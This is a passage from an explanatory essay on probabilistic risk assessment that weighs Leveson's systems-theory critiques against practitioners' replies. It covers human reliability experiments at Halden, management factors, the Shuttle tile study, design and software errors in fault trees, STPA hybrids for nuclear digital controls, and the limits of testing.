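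One team had estimated a 0.025 probability that a crew would miss the leak. If that had been right, the chance of seven separate crews all missing it would have been about 6 in a trillion. The team assumed that once operators were following the emergency procedures, they had nothing left to diagnose. Another team made the same assumption about the burst tube and predicted a failure probability of 0.02, but half the crews failed. Teams often underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest tasks, although some teams did better.

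The teams also disagreed with one another. Even with the highest and lowest predictions for each task excluded, the rest could differ by a factor of up to about a hundred in the burst-tube scenarios. In a second pair of scenarios, in which the steam generators lost their water supply, the usual spread was about tenfold or slightly more. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. This matters because regulators often assume that a simple method will err on the safe side and use it to decide which errors need a closer look.

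The methods did have some success. Taken together, the predicted error probabilities mostly rose with the difficulty the crews experienced, especially among the harder tasks. When a method required analysts to describe how a crew might go wrong, they often anticipated what the crews did. But these better descriptions did not reliably lead to better probability estimates, because the methods lacked a dependable way to convert a description into a probability. Some teams of analysts correctly identified a serious difficulty but still assigned a low probability of error.

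Many analysts also assumed that detailed procedures would lead all crews to act in much the same way. But crews moved through the procedures at different speeds, divided work differently and varied in how willing they were to act on their own judgment. Most methods estimate the performance of one representative crew. An average can still be correct if some crews do well and others badly, but it hides a problem that the plant's managers could address through training.

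The experiment was better at showing that estimates for difficult tasks were too low than at confirming low estimates for easy ones. When none of 14 crews failed, the NRC calculated that the true failure probability could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.13. Two analysts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand and both fit the result. PRAs often need small probabilities like these, and checking them would take hundreds or thousands of simulator trials.

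Leveson and Thomas claim that human failures follow no random pattern and so cannot have probabilities. Each crew in the experiment had reasons for what it did, but half of the crews still failed in the harder burst-tube scenario, and that fraction is a reasonable basis for predicting how similar crews would do in the same situation. Vesely and colleagues make the general point that "random" in a PRA means that a probability distribution can describe the pattern of failures, not that the failures have no cause. The experiment does, however, support Leveson's view that the worst errors come from what operators understand about the plant, and that analysts who look mainly for slips will miss them.

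### When one error follows another

A PRA has to estimate the chance that a crew makes two mistakes in the same accident, just as it has to estimate the chance that two valves stick. THERP offers rules for this. For a moderate degree of dependence, if N is the ordinary probability of the second error, its probability after a first error becomes

(1 + 6N) / 7

With N = 0.01, this is about 0.15, or 15 times what it would be if the tasks were independent. Analysts choose the degree of dependence by asking, for example, whether the same crew performs both tasks, in the same place and with the same procedure.

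The second pair of scenarios at Halden tested this idea. With no water reaching the steam generators, the crews had to start an emergency cooling technique before the generators boiled dry. In the harder version, two of the three water-level readings were wrong. Seven of ten crews missed the deadline, but all seven then started the technique in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Most of the analysts had used the THERP rules and expected that a crew that failed once would be likely to fail again. One team of analysts put the chance of the second failure at 0.312. The analysts had considered fixed features, such as the crew and the location, while the crews were reacting to changing plant conditions and new information.

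Dependence between human errors remains an unsolved problem in ordinary practice. *Enhancement of Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools* (Vedros, Boring and colleagues, 2021) names it as one of three priorities for improving American reactor assessments, and reports that the science behind the industry's tools had changed little in over two decades. Its proposals include modeling linked errors much like common-cause failures, and having the software set a minimum for the joint probability of several errors. The minimum keeps analysts from multiplying individual probabilities into an absurdly small number, but it doesn't show which errors are linked or why.

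### Do better methods bring agreement?

In the international study, different teams mostly used different methods, so it was hard to separate the effects of a method from those of the people using it. The NRC therefore organized a second study at an American plant. Nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams per method, to predict how four crews would perform on five tasks. The analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors, as they would for a real PRA.

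This time the predictions varied less and generally matched the difficulty of the tasks better. The visits may have helped, but some analysts had also taken part in the first study and most knew its results. In several cases, teams that used the same method reached similar probabilities for different reasons, so agreement on a number is weak evidence that analysts have found the right cause. For example, one team might expect trouble diagnosing the problem and another might expect trouble carrying out the response. The PRA's total would hardly change, but the first team would recommend clearer displays and the second might ask for simpler controls.

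French and colleagues distinguish between using human reliability analysis formatively, to learn where people are likely to go wrong and improve the design, and using it summatively, to help show that a plant meets a numerical safety target. They see much promise in the formative use but judge the methods too weak for the summative use as regulators practice it. The Halden results justify that judgment for the difficult diagnoses. They don't show that every human error probability is worthless, and a poor estimate is tolerable if raising it tenfold hardly changes the PRA's total.

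French and colleagues also object that the methods focus on sequences of low-level tasks, whereas some failures begin with strategy, culture or the way an organization handles warnings. SPAR-H has a "work processes" factor that covers influences including safety culture and management support, and a poor rating doubles the probability of a diagnosis error. But the rating affects only the operator's task, while managers also decide who maintains the valves and whether anyone tests them.

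### Adding managers to the model

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, and her colleagues developed a more direct approach. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) set it out in *The SAM Framework*, where SAM stands for System, Action and Management. The analyst begins with an ordinary PRA of the physical system and identifies the events that contribute most to the risk. The next step is to ask which decisions and actions by workers change the probabilities of those events. Only then does the analyst ask how managers affect those actions through pay, training, staffing, schedules and rules. If M is a management policy and a is one of the actions that workers may take, then

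P(accident given M) = sum over actions of P(a given M) × P(accident given a)

Consider the relief valves again, with common causes ignored for simplicity. A technician is supposed to test them every month. If the technician does so, each valve sticks with probability 0.01, and both stick with probability 0.0001. If the technician skips the tests, each sticks with probability 0.05 and both with probability 0.0025. Suppose that technicians skip the tests 5 percent of the time under the existing policy, but 30 percent of the time if the company starts paying a bonus for finishing early. The probability that both valves stick is then

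- without the bonus: 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.00022
- with the bonus: 0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.30 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.00082

The bonus nearly quadruples the risk without changing any part of the tank. The calculation also links the failures of the two valves, because a technician who skips the tests neglects both valves.

Estimating the figures of 5 and 30 percent is the difficult part. SAM includes several models of how people form intentions, in which a worker may weigh costs and benefits, settle for an option that seems good enough, or follow a rule. Another model covers mistakes in carrying out the intention. These models help an analyst understand why a bonus might lead someone to skip a test, but they don't supply the percentages, which usually have to come from experts or company records. Leveson's complaint that analysts invent a figure for management applies most strongly here.

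Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh (2009) later built a richer model in *Incorporating Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, combining fault trees and event sequences with Bayesian networks and system dynamics. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead into it. System dynamics simulates how quantities such as workload and experience change over time. They tried the combination on aircraft maintenance. A companion paper by Mohaghegh and Mosleh supplied the theory, a framework called SoTeRiA (Socio-Technical Risk Analysis) that traces paths from an organization's structure and culture to the performance of its equipment and staff.

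A Bayesian network can represent a cause such as steady pressure to cut costs better than a plain fault tree can, because a factor in the network can have several levels and make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. It also needs more data. If maintenance quality depends on five factors with three levels each, a full table has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and an analyst must find or assume a probability for each. Simplifying rules reduce the number of judgments, but they are also assumptions about how organizations work.

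### The Space Shuttle's tiles

The best-known application of this kind of analysis concerned the Space Shuttle's heat shield. The orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, had more than 20,000 tiles glued to its surface to protect it as it returned through the atmosphere. In *PRA as a Management Tool*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1993) asked how likely NASA was to lose an orbiter because tiles came off, and how the organization of maintenance affected that risk.

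They divided the orbiter's surface into zones and considered the same chain of events in each. A tile might come off because debris struck it or because its bond was weak, and neighboring tiles might follow. Heat might then burn through the aluminum skin, and the damage might disable something essential underneath. They estimated that tile failure would cause the loss of an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights. About 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the risk. Some of the most critical tiles were outside the hottest areas, because the risk also depended on what lay beneath a tile.

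In the organizational part of the study, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck said that bonds might be weak because of time pressure, the low status of tile work, turnover among technicians, and conflicts between contractors who worried about liability. They also recommended more random testing of bonds. Using these findings and the map of critical tiles, managers could assign experienced technicians and extra inspections where a weak bond would be most dangerous, instead of treating every tile alike.

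In 2003 a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck the orbiter *Columbia* during launch. The orbiter broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died. The tile study had treated debris as an important hazard, but the foam hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing rather than a tile. The study did not predict the accident, though it had directed attention to debris and to the management of the heat shield.

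Leveson wrote in 2011 that there was no effective way to include management and safety culture in a PRA. The tile study is a good counterexample if "effective" means useful for finding and correcting organizational weaknesses. The researchers learned about the problems of pay, time and status by studying how the work was done, not from the diagram, but the PRA then helped them see where those problems mattered most. Leveson's claim is much harder to refute if "effective" means able to measure how much a given policy changes the accident rate. The figure of one in 1,000 is for the loss of an orbiter through tile failure, and it doesn't show how much of that risk came from time pressure or staff turnover.

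### What a plant's own records contain

Vesely and colleagues give a simpler reply that doesn't require modeling management. They agree that PRAs generally don't include management explicitly, but argue that failure data from the plant itself implicitly include management's effects. If managers neglect the pumps, for example, the pumps fail more often, and the PRA uses that higher failure rate.

This is a sound argument for an established plant with stable management and equipment that fails often enough to leave a record. An observed failure rate may even be better than an explicit model, since it depends less on a theory of organizations. But the argument does not cover data from other plants. An analyst who uses the industry's average pump failure rate also assumes the industry's average management, which may be better or worse than the plant's own. Few plants have enough failures of their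 own to do without such data.

The reply also fails when management changes after the data were gathered. Suppose a plant's records show 20 failures in 2,000 demands on its relief valves, a rate of 1 percent. New owners then cut maintenance, and the true rate rises to 3 percent. Over the next year, the valves fail six times in 200 demands. The pooled record now shows 26 failures in 2,200 demands, or about 1.2 percent. For two valves that fail independently, a PRA using the pooled rate would put the chance of both failing at about 0.00014, when it is now 0.0009.

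An analyst who looked at the last year separately would see six failures where the old rate predicted two, and would have reason to suspect a change. But if the valves had originally failed only once in 1,000 demands, a threefold increase would raise the expected number of failures in that year from 0.2 to 0.6. The most likely count would be zero in either case, so the increase would be hard to detect from the records. A decline in management can therefore stay hidden longest where the equipment is safest.

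Separate records can also hide outages that coincide, as in the calculation with five safeguards. Most plants have never had a serious accident, so they have no record of how their operators perform in one. To estimate operator errors in such accidents, analysts rely on simulators, general tables and judgment. These reflect a particular plant's management only if someone adjusts for it.

Some organizational weaknesses may not appear in any component's failure records. In 2005 staff discovered a leak at THORP, a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. French and colleagues report that signs of a problem had been available for some months. People misread or dismissed them because they believed that a relatively modern plant built to a high standard did not have such faults. Equipment data count an instrument that correctly indicates a leak as a success, even if staff dismiss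 the reading.

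## Can fault trees represent design errors and accidents in which nothing breaks?

Leveson describes an Air Force system with two relief valves to protect it from excessive pressure. The operator was supposed to open the first by sending a command, and to open the backup if the first stayed shut. One day the operator sent the command and the indicator lights showed that the first valve was open, although it had not moved. The operator therefore did not open the backup, and the system exploded. Investigators found that the lights' circuit detected electrical power at the valve, not its position, so the lights showed only that the operator had sent the command.

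The first valve had stuck, but the lights came on as they were wired to, and the operator responded sensibly to what they showed. The analysts who carried out an extensive PRA of the system had correctly judged that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had overlooked the wiring.

### Drawing the missing branch

A fault tree could have included the error. Let A and B be the sticking of valves 1 and 2, and let D be the condition that the lights show power instead of position. Valve 2 stays shut if it sticks or if the lights give the operator no reason to open it. The system therefore has no relief when

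A and (B or D)

Suppose each valve sticks on one demand in a hundred, as in the earlier tank examples. Without D, the chance of losing both is 0.0001. But D has been true of this system since someone wired the circuit, rather than occurring by chance, so the expression reduces to A, and the chance of having no relief is 0.01.

An analyst who had not seen the wiring diagram could treat D as uncertain. If one such circuit in ten had the flaw, the result would be 0.01 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.0011. Leveson writes that the probability of this design error was not quantifiable. Looking at the diagram and correcting the circuit would be better, but the tree would still have been useful because it would have shown that the backup gave no protection against a stuck valve. An engineer can act on that without a probability.

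It is harder to say what would have led an analyst to think of D, since a tree includes only what its author has thought of. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) gives the example of a tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system. It has boxes for a missing alert and for an air traffic controller who mistakes the alert for a false alarm, but none for a controller who doesn't notice the alert.

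Thomas also reproduces a tree from the original study at Bell Laboratories, where engineers developed the technique in 1961. In this tree, a hot water tank ruptures if its relief valve fails to open and the temperature device, the controller or the gas valve also fails. Every basic event is a component failure, so the tree has no box for a relief valve that opens but is too small.

Fault tree practice does help by telling analysts to look for each event's immediate causes and not jump ahead to distant ones. An analyst who followed this rule from "Operator does not open valve 2" would reach "Operator believes valve 1 is open", then "Lights are on while valve 1 is shut", and then ask what turns the lights on. An analyst who wrote "Operator error, 0.01" and stopped would miss these causes. Thomas points out that the method has no rule for when to stop, and that analysts often stop when the causes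 are no longer obvious.

STPA is a better prompt in this case because it requires the analyst to ask how feedback could mislead a controller. A checklist would also have worked, because this kind of design error has caused accidents before. The light at Three Mile Island had the same kind of flaw, since it showed that the valve had been ordered shut, not that it had closed. Leveson reports that such wiring has contributed to a surprising number of accidents. A checklist is much less help with design errors that have not yet caused accidents.

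### Equipment that runs but does not do its job

Jack Crawford, the weapons safety specialist who objected to beta factors, thought that PRA directs attention to broken parts and away from accidents in which everything works as designed. His example was a proposed antitank mine that, in certain conditions, would have killed soldiers who followed the correct drill for laying it. He also cited a British government booklet that described 34 control system failures and attributed none of them to random hardware failure. The booklet's examples may not be typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common such accidents are, but they show that a list of component failures can miss a great deal.

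Vesely and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish a failure to operate, in which too few components run, from a failure to function, in which the components run but the system doesn't do what is required of it. An air conditioner may run without cooling the control room. A spray system may spray without washing radioactive particles out of the air, and a booster rocket may fire with too little thrust to reach orbit. They concede that most PRAs model only failures to operate. They consider this acceptable for a system that has already worked in service, or for a copy of one, but say that analysts of a new system must state clearly which kind of failure they have modeled.

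They add that a PRA can include functional failures and that many nuclear assessments do. Analysts model how quickly safety systems and operators respond, and how performance changes with temperature, flow and pressure. The models include steam binding, in which steam gets into a pump and stops it from moving water, and water hammer, a pressure surge that can damage pipes. Analysts also model the forces on a valve that must close against the flow and pressure of an accident, which may be much greater than those in a routine test.

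Such models need continuous quantities as well as events that either happen or don't. For example, suppose the reaction in the tank gives off an average of 7 kilograms of gas a second, with a standard deviation of 1, and an open relief valve can release an average of 10 kilograms a second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two rates are independent and normally distributed, the margin between them averages 3, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12. The chance that gas forms faster than the open valve can release it is about 0.004. The backup won't help in that case if it opens only when the first valve stays shut.

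The analyst can put "Valve 1 opens but cannot keep up" under an OR gate at the top of the tree. This event involves no broken part, and it is more than three times as likely as the loss of both valves, which had a probability of 0.00108 under the beta-factor model. The estimate's accuracy depends on the two distributions, particularly at their extremes, where there are few data. Engineers can improve it by testing valves and measuring reactions.

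This reply answers the claim that PRA can only represent things that break. It is weaker on whether PRA can find the cause, because a performance model rests on the same assumptions about the process as the design. At Moerdijk, a performance model based on the designers' belief about the catalyst would have predicted no gas from the reaction, and the safeguards would have appeared adequate.

### Whether software fails

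Design errors matter most in software, because a program has no parts that wear out. Leveson describes software as the design of a machine without the physical machine. She believes faulty requirements cause most of the danger, and cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system.

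A program can be reliable, in that it always does what its specification requires, and still be unsafe. Thomas complains that analysts either leave software errors out of fault trees or put them in a single box labeled "software failure", which they don't break down further.

Practitioners who put software into PRAs can accept all of this. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020), in *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis*, agree that code doesn't fail at random the way mechanical parts do. A fault is a fixed part of the program that stays dormant until certain inputs activate it. Because the inputs vary, the program has a probability of failing on a given demand.

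Suppose a computer opens the relief valve when the pressure passes a limit. To filter out electrical noise, its program discards any reading that is much higher than the one before. This works when pressure climbs slowly. In a rapid rise, the program discards the true readings and leaves the valve shut. It will do this every time the same rise occurs, so nothing about the program is random. But if one pressure rise in 500 is that fast, the program fails on one demand in 500, and an analyst can use a probability of 0.002. Leveson's examples have this form. The US military lost one F-18 after a mechanical failure made inputs arrive faster than its software could handle, and another after it got into a position that engineers had assumed was impossible.

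The failure probability depends on both the program and the conditions in which it is used. If the plant changed its catalyst and one rise in ten became that fast, the probability would go from 0.002 to 0.1 without any change in the code. The European rocket Ariane 5 had a similar problem. Its guidance software came partly from Ariane 4, but the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and a number in the program grew too large for the space reserved for it. According to Crawford, the estimated chance of a successful mission had been 98.5 percent, but the design ensured that the rocket would be lost about 40 seconds after launch.

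Vesely and colleagues answer that a single failure is too little evidence for a statistical comparison between predicted and actual causes. This reply holds for a rocket lost to a rare combination of events, but it doesn't help much here, because the same software would have failed every time on the same flight path.

Leveson herself once used fault trees on software. In *Analyzing Software Safety* (1983), she and Harvey started from a dangerous output and worked backward through a program's statements to see whether any input could produce it. In the relief valve program, the top event would be "No command to open while pressure is above the limit". The program sends the command whenever its stored pressure is above the limit, so the stored value must be too low. That can happen if the program discarded the latest reading because it had jumped. The analyst must then ask a chemical engineer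 whether the real pressure could jump that much. If it couldn't, the analyst can rule out that branch of the tree.

This method can find design errors as well as represent them, but someone must first specify which outputs are dangerous. It also becomes laborious as programs grow, and it doesn't produce a probability.

NASA took a different approach in its context-based software risk model, which the 2011 edition of its guide to PRA describes. Analysts look for the situations in which software might do harm and estimate

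P(loss from software) = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(unsafe response given context)

This has the same form as ATHEANA's treatment of operators who are misled by their instruments. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how the method could work. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs could produce a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded during descent. Leveson reports that the software requirements didn't mention this noise or specify that the sensors should be ignored above 40 meters, and the engines probably shut down too early as a result. Here the context is a false signal high above the ground. Engineers could estimate its probability by unfolding the legs in a laboratory, then feed the signal to the software and see whether it shuts off the engines. The second factor would be close to 0 or 1, and they would correct the program if it was 1.

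The model thus moves much of the uncertainty from the code to physical events that engineers can measure, but they still have to anticipate the false signal.

### Putting STPA scenarios into fault trees

Since the late 2010s, several groups in the American nuclear industry have used STPA to search for such scenarios and fault trees to combine them. Bao and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, applied such a method to a digital system that shuts down a reactor. The system has four divisions, each with its own sensors and processors. One set of processors compares readings such as coolant flow and steam pressure with fixed limits. Others combine the results and send a command to breakers, which release the control rods into the reactor.

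The researchers first drew an ordinary fault tree of hardware failures, whose top event was "System fails to shut down the reactor when needed". They then drew the control structure, one layer of redundancy at a time, and used STPA's checklist to list unsafe control actions, such as a processor sending the shutdown command too late or not at all. They added these to the tree as basic events beside the hardware failures. An unnecessary shutdown command can also cause losses, but they left it out because it doesn't contribute to this top event.

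Because the four divisions used identical equipment, the researchers also added events in which all processors of one type make the same software error. They then used a computer program to find the minimal cut sets. For the main automatic system alone, any one of 13 events was enough to prevent a shutdown. Five were common-cause hardware failures. The other eight were software errors, because each of four types of processor or module could send either no command or a late one. When the researchers included the separate backup system and the operators' manual controls, the smallest cut sets contained four events.

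The fault tree showed which unsafe actions could defeat all four divisions and how much protection the backups added. STPA alone would not have given these results. Bao and colleagues observe that analysts who use STPA usually consider redundancy only in the last step, and don't appear to have used the method specifically to find common-cause failures in digital controls.

But the basic events are still rather general. "All processors send the command too late" describes what goes wrong at the output without identifying the error behind it. Bao and colleagues suggest two possible causes, slow processing and a wrong steam pressure reading, and leave the details to software engineers and other specialists. The fault tree divides Thomas's single box for software failure into many, arranged by processor and type of action, but much of the search for design errors remains to be done.

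Attaching events to commands also makes it harder to trace errors in feedback. The lights in the Air Force accident issued no command, so a tree like this would show them only as a reason the operator failed to act. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reports an extension, developed in 2022, that also traces software failures through the digital feedback paths.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored a similar method called HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems). *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power* (Williams and Clark, 2019) demonstrates it on a hypothetical but realistic system that supplies water to a reactor's steam generators. The conventional fault tree had 36 cut sets, and adding unsafe control actions raised the number to 256. Of these, 120 combined unsafe control actions with hardware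 failures, and 100 consisted of unsafe control actions alone, so the system could be lost without any hardware failure. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so engineers could concentrate on the other ten.

Such hybrids support a good part of the critics' case, because the industry would have had little reason to borrow another method if fault trees had been enough to find these hazards. Williams and Clark write that fault tree analysis "struggles to identify new failure modes" in digital equipment, while STPA excels at it. They don't work for Leveson, and they were trying to improve nuclear risk assessment, not replace it. NRC staff who worked on STPA also considered it a suitable complement to the agency's existing activities.

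The hybrids support the practitioners' view that fault trees can represent design errors and accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts found unsafe commands by studying how the system is controlled, then combined them with AND and OR gates and solved the tree with standard fault-tree algebra. Leveson and Thomas object that breaking a system into parts hides the interactions between them. In these examples, the analysts identified some interactions before building the tree and then included them in it, which worked at least for interactions that they could state as events. Measuring how many more hazards STPA finds than other methods requires experiments that compare them.

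Of the two hybrids, only the one by Bao and colleagues includes a calculated cut-set probability. Williams and Clark leave the unsafe control actions as undeveloped events.

### How many tests a probability needs

Bao and colleagues chose the event in which the processors that compare readings with limits all fail to send a shutdown signal. They began with the worldwide operating record of nuclear safety software, which showed no failures in 4,457 demands. Since zero failures don't prove a probability of zero, they combined this record with a prior estimate. Its most likely value was 1 in 10,000, chosen because that is the failure probability associated with the strictest level in an international safety standard. This gave an average of 0.000204 failures per demand.

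They then adjusted this figure for the quality of the software's development. They used THERP, the method created for plant operators, to estimate how likely programmers were to make mistakes in tasks such as defining interfaces and writing specifications. The resulting chance of a fault was 0.0103 for typical safety software and 0.00943 for the software in question, so they reduced the failure probability to 0.000187. Finally, they applied a beta factor of 0.05 for errors that affect all the processors, which gave 0.00000934, or about 1 in 107,000.

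The adjustment for development quality changes the result by only 8 percent, so its flaws hardly matter here. One flaw is that the analysis treats an error in developing the code as more than seven times as likely as an error in its requirements, whereas Leveson puts most of the blame on requirements.

The beta factor matters much more. Bao and colleagues took it from published values for safety systems, which range from 0.001 for good engineering to 0.25 for poor. But identical programs that receive the same inputs will make the same error. In the relief valve example, a second computer running the same program would discard the same readings, so beta would be 1. For the reactor system, a beta of 1 would raise the estimate twentyfold, to 0.000187. The true beta probably lies between the value they used and 1, since processors can receive slightly different inputs at slightly different times.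 Rolland and Schneider (2022), in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, warn that similar inputs arriving at the same time could make software shared between divisions fail throughout a system.

Rolland and Schneider had a more basic problem when they modeled a real digital system that starts a plant's emergency generator and connects equipment to it in the right order. Records often didn't show whether hardware or software had caused a past failure. Technicians had to restart the system whenever they replaced a part, so the restart, rather than the new part, may have fixed the problem. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, still list common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates among the challenges of digital controls.

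Testing can supply some of the missing data, but there is a limit to how small a probability it can support. If a program fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers need enough tests that a program with that failure probability would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

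e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

The 4,457 successful demands therefore support a failure probability below about 0.0007. Supporting a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 demands without a failure, which may be feasible for a protection system if engineers can simulate demands quickly. Supporting the estimate of 0.00000934 would take about 320,000. Most of the difference between 0.0007 and that estimate comes from the prior and the beta factor, not from observed performance.

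Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that life-critical software that runs continuously would need an impossible amount of testing to show that it is reliable enough. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of writing several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities, because no feasible amount of testing could show that the versions fail independently.

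Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that a program has run for t hours without failing, and that nobody had useful evidence about its failure rate beforehand. On a standard assumption about such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure thus has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. Someone who had good reasons to trust the program before the test can be more confident, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons rather than from the test.

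All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that nobody changes the program, and that the testers can recognize a wrong output. Recognizing a wrong output is even harder for a learned component without a full specification. Flawed requirements can both make the tests unlike real use and keep testers from recognizing wrong outputs. Engineers who don't expect false signals from a lander's legs won't include them in the tests. If the requirements tell a program to discard sudden jumps in pressure, a tester who checks it against those requirements will count the discarded readings as a success.

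The limit may not apply to very simple devices. The NRC has accepted that a component has no potential for software common-cause failure if engineers have tested every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. A device with 20 on-off inputs and no memory has about a million combinations, which a computer can test. But few useful programs are this simple, and Bao and colleagues caution that even exhaustive testing doesn't remove all concern.

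The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, proposed a method in *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021) that avoids estimating a failure probability for software. Analysts assume in the plant's PRA that the digital system fails completely, and calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. If the increase is more than one event in 1,000 years, engineers must change the design. Smaller increases call for precautions in four grades of strictness. The analysts then use STPA to find scenarios that could lead to a loss, and score the precautions against each one. The NRC's *Request to Return and Replace Nuclear Energy Institute Technical Report NEI 20-07* (March 2024) made public the institute's request to replace the document.

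Under this proposal, analysts use PRA to estimate the probabilities of pipe breaks and pump failures, for which there are data, and STPA to search for design errors. Assuming that the software fails completely is cautious if the danger is that it does nothing, but may not be cautious enough if it could issue a harmful command, such as closing a valve that needs to stay open. The PRA would have to include those commands separately.

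## Can event trees represent feedback and gradual change?

Critics often call fault trees and event trees "linear". They may mean that each effect in a tree has only one cause, that a tree can't contain loops, or that it describes a system that never changes. Answering one of these criticisms may not answer the others.

### What "linear" means

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) defines linear causality as event A causing event B, with B having no demonstrable effect on A. She distinguishes this from mathematical linearity, where the output changes in proportion to the input, and thinks "sequential" would be a better word than "linear".

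Her example is a tank in which moisture causes corrosion, corrosion weakens the metal, and the weakened metal bursts because the operating pressure is too high for it. She writes that each event in such a chain is both necessary and sufficient for the next. But the burst requires both weak metal and high pressure, so weak metal alone is not sufficient. The claim also fails for fault trees in general, because when a gate has several inputs, no single input is sufficient under an AND gate or necessary under an OR gate.

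Leveson explains the gates correctly a few pages earlier, using the philosopher John Stuart Mill's definition of a cause as the whole set of conditions that guarantees an event. A fire, for example, needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition. An AND gate joins the conditions in one such set, and an OR gate joins alternative sets. Leveson still classes a chain with gates as linear, so her objection can't be that trees allow only one cause per effect.

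She lists three patterns that systems theory adds to the simple chain: several causes of one event, one condition that affects several events, and causal loops. Fault trees already have gates for several causes, and a shared basic event can represent a condition, such as budget cuts, that affects several events. The points still to be answered are causal loops and her complaint that event chains treat a system as "a static, unchanging structure".

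### Does STAMP need a new idea of cause?

In October 2013 Leveson argued about causes with Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at the University of Bielefeld who had his own method of accident analysis, Why-Because Analysis. In *The bomb again*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, Ladkin (2013) traced two ideas of cause to the philosopher David Hume. The first is constant conjunction, in which B regularly follows A. It suits road accidents, which are frequent enough for statistics. The second is counterfactual, and counts a factor as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Airline crash investigators use this second idea because crashes are too rare for statistics. Ladkin believed that Leveson had announced a new conception of causality, and asked why she didn't choose a different word for it.

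Leveson (2013), in *Sorry about message just sent*, denied having done so. She said she had proposed a new model of how accidents happen, based on systems theory, that included the older models as a subset. Engineers developed thermodynamics to explain steam engines and why they exploded, and she thought today's more complex systems likewise needed new concepts.

The counterfactual test can be applied to any kind of factor. An investigator can ask whether the gas at Bhopal would have escaped if the company had not cut maintenance, though the answer may be hard to establish. Ladkin's argument therefore shows that engineers can accept organizational causes without redefining "cause", and Leveson's reply is consistent with that. Her point about new kinds of systems is about which causes engineers should look for. The test does little to help them find those causes, because someone has to suggest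 a factor before anyone can test it.

The test also gives odd results when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the tank's relief valves lose power on a day when the maintenance crew has left them both shut off. Either problem would be enough to rupture the tank, so removing only one would not have prevented the rupture, and neither passes the test. A fault tree easily represents this case with an OR gate. Elsewhere, Ladkin describes causes as "jointly sufficient and severally necessary" and accepts that a full definition needs more criteria.

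The two also disagreed about feedback. Ladkin recalled that colleagues in Braunschweig had used both methods to analyze a derailment at Brühl. The STAMP analysis had identified many organizational features of the German railways, but he complained that STAMP "wanted to see cycles where things were acyclic". Leveson answered that feedback control loops are not cycles. Ladkin replied that they are, in the standard graph-theory sense, because following the arrows on a block diagram leads back to the starting point. Leveson (2013), in *the bomb again*, quoted this reply and declined to continue the argument by email.

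Ladkin was right about the block diagram, but a diagram of the equipment is different from a history of the accident. A valve that moves at 10:01 can change the pressure at 10:02 but not at 10:00. So even if the equipment contains a loop, an investigator who traces causes through the history never returns to the same event and can apply the counterfactual test at each step.

Ladkin's best argument drew on Constance Perrin's book about incidents at nuclear plants. Perrin found a conflict between how a plant's organization was supposed to work and how its operators, most of them from the nuclear navy, expected it to work. Leveson said that STPA covers this as a case of inconsistent mental models. Ladkin answered that anyone can add a concept to a method, and asked whether analysts using Leveson's approach would have reached Perrin's conclusion without having read Perrin's book. Critics ask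 the same question about fault trees, and it is just as fair to ask it about STAMP.

### Unrolling a loop in time

Suppose a controller reads the pressure in a tank once a minute and adjusts a vent. On a block diagram, the arrows run from the tank to the sensor, then to the controller, the vent, and back to the tank. To turn this loop into a tree, the analyst gives each reading and action a time. The pressure at 10:00 determines the reading at 10:00, which determines how the controller moves the vent, which affects the pressure at 10:01. Each minute becomes a new level of the event tree, with a branch for each possible outcome.

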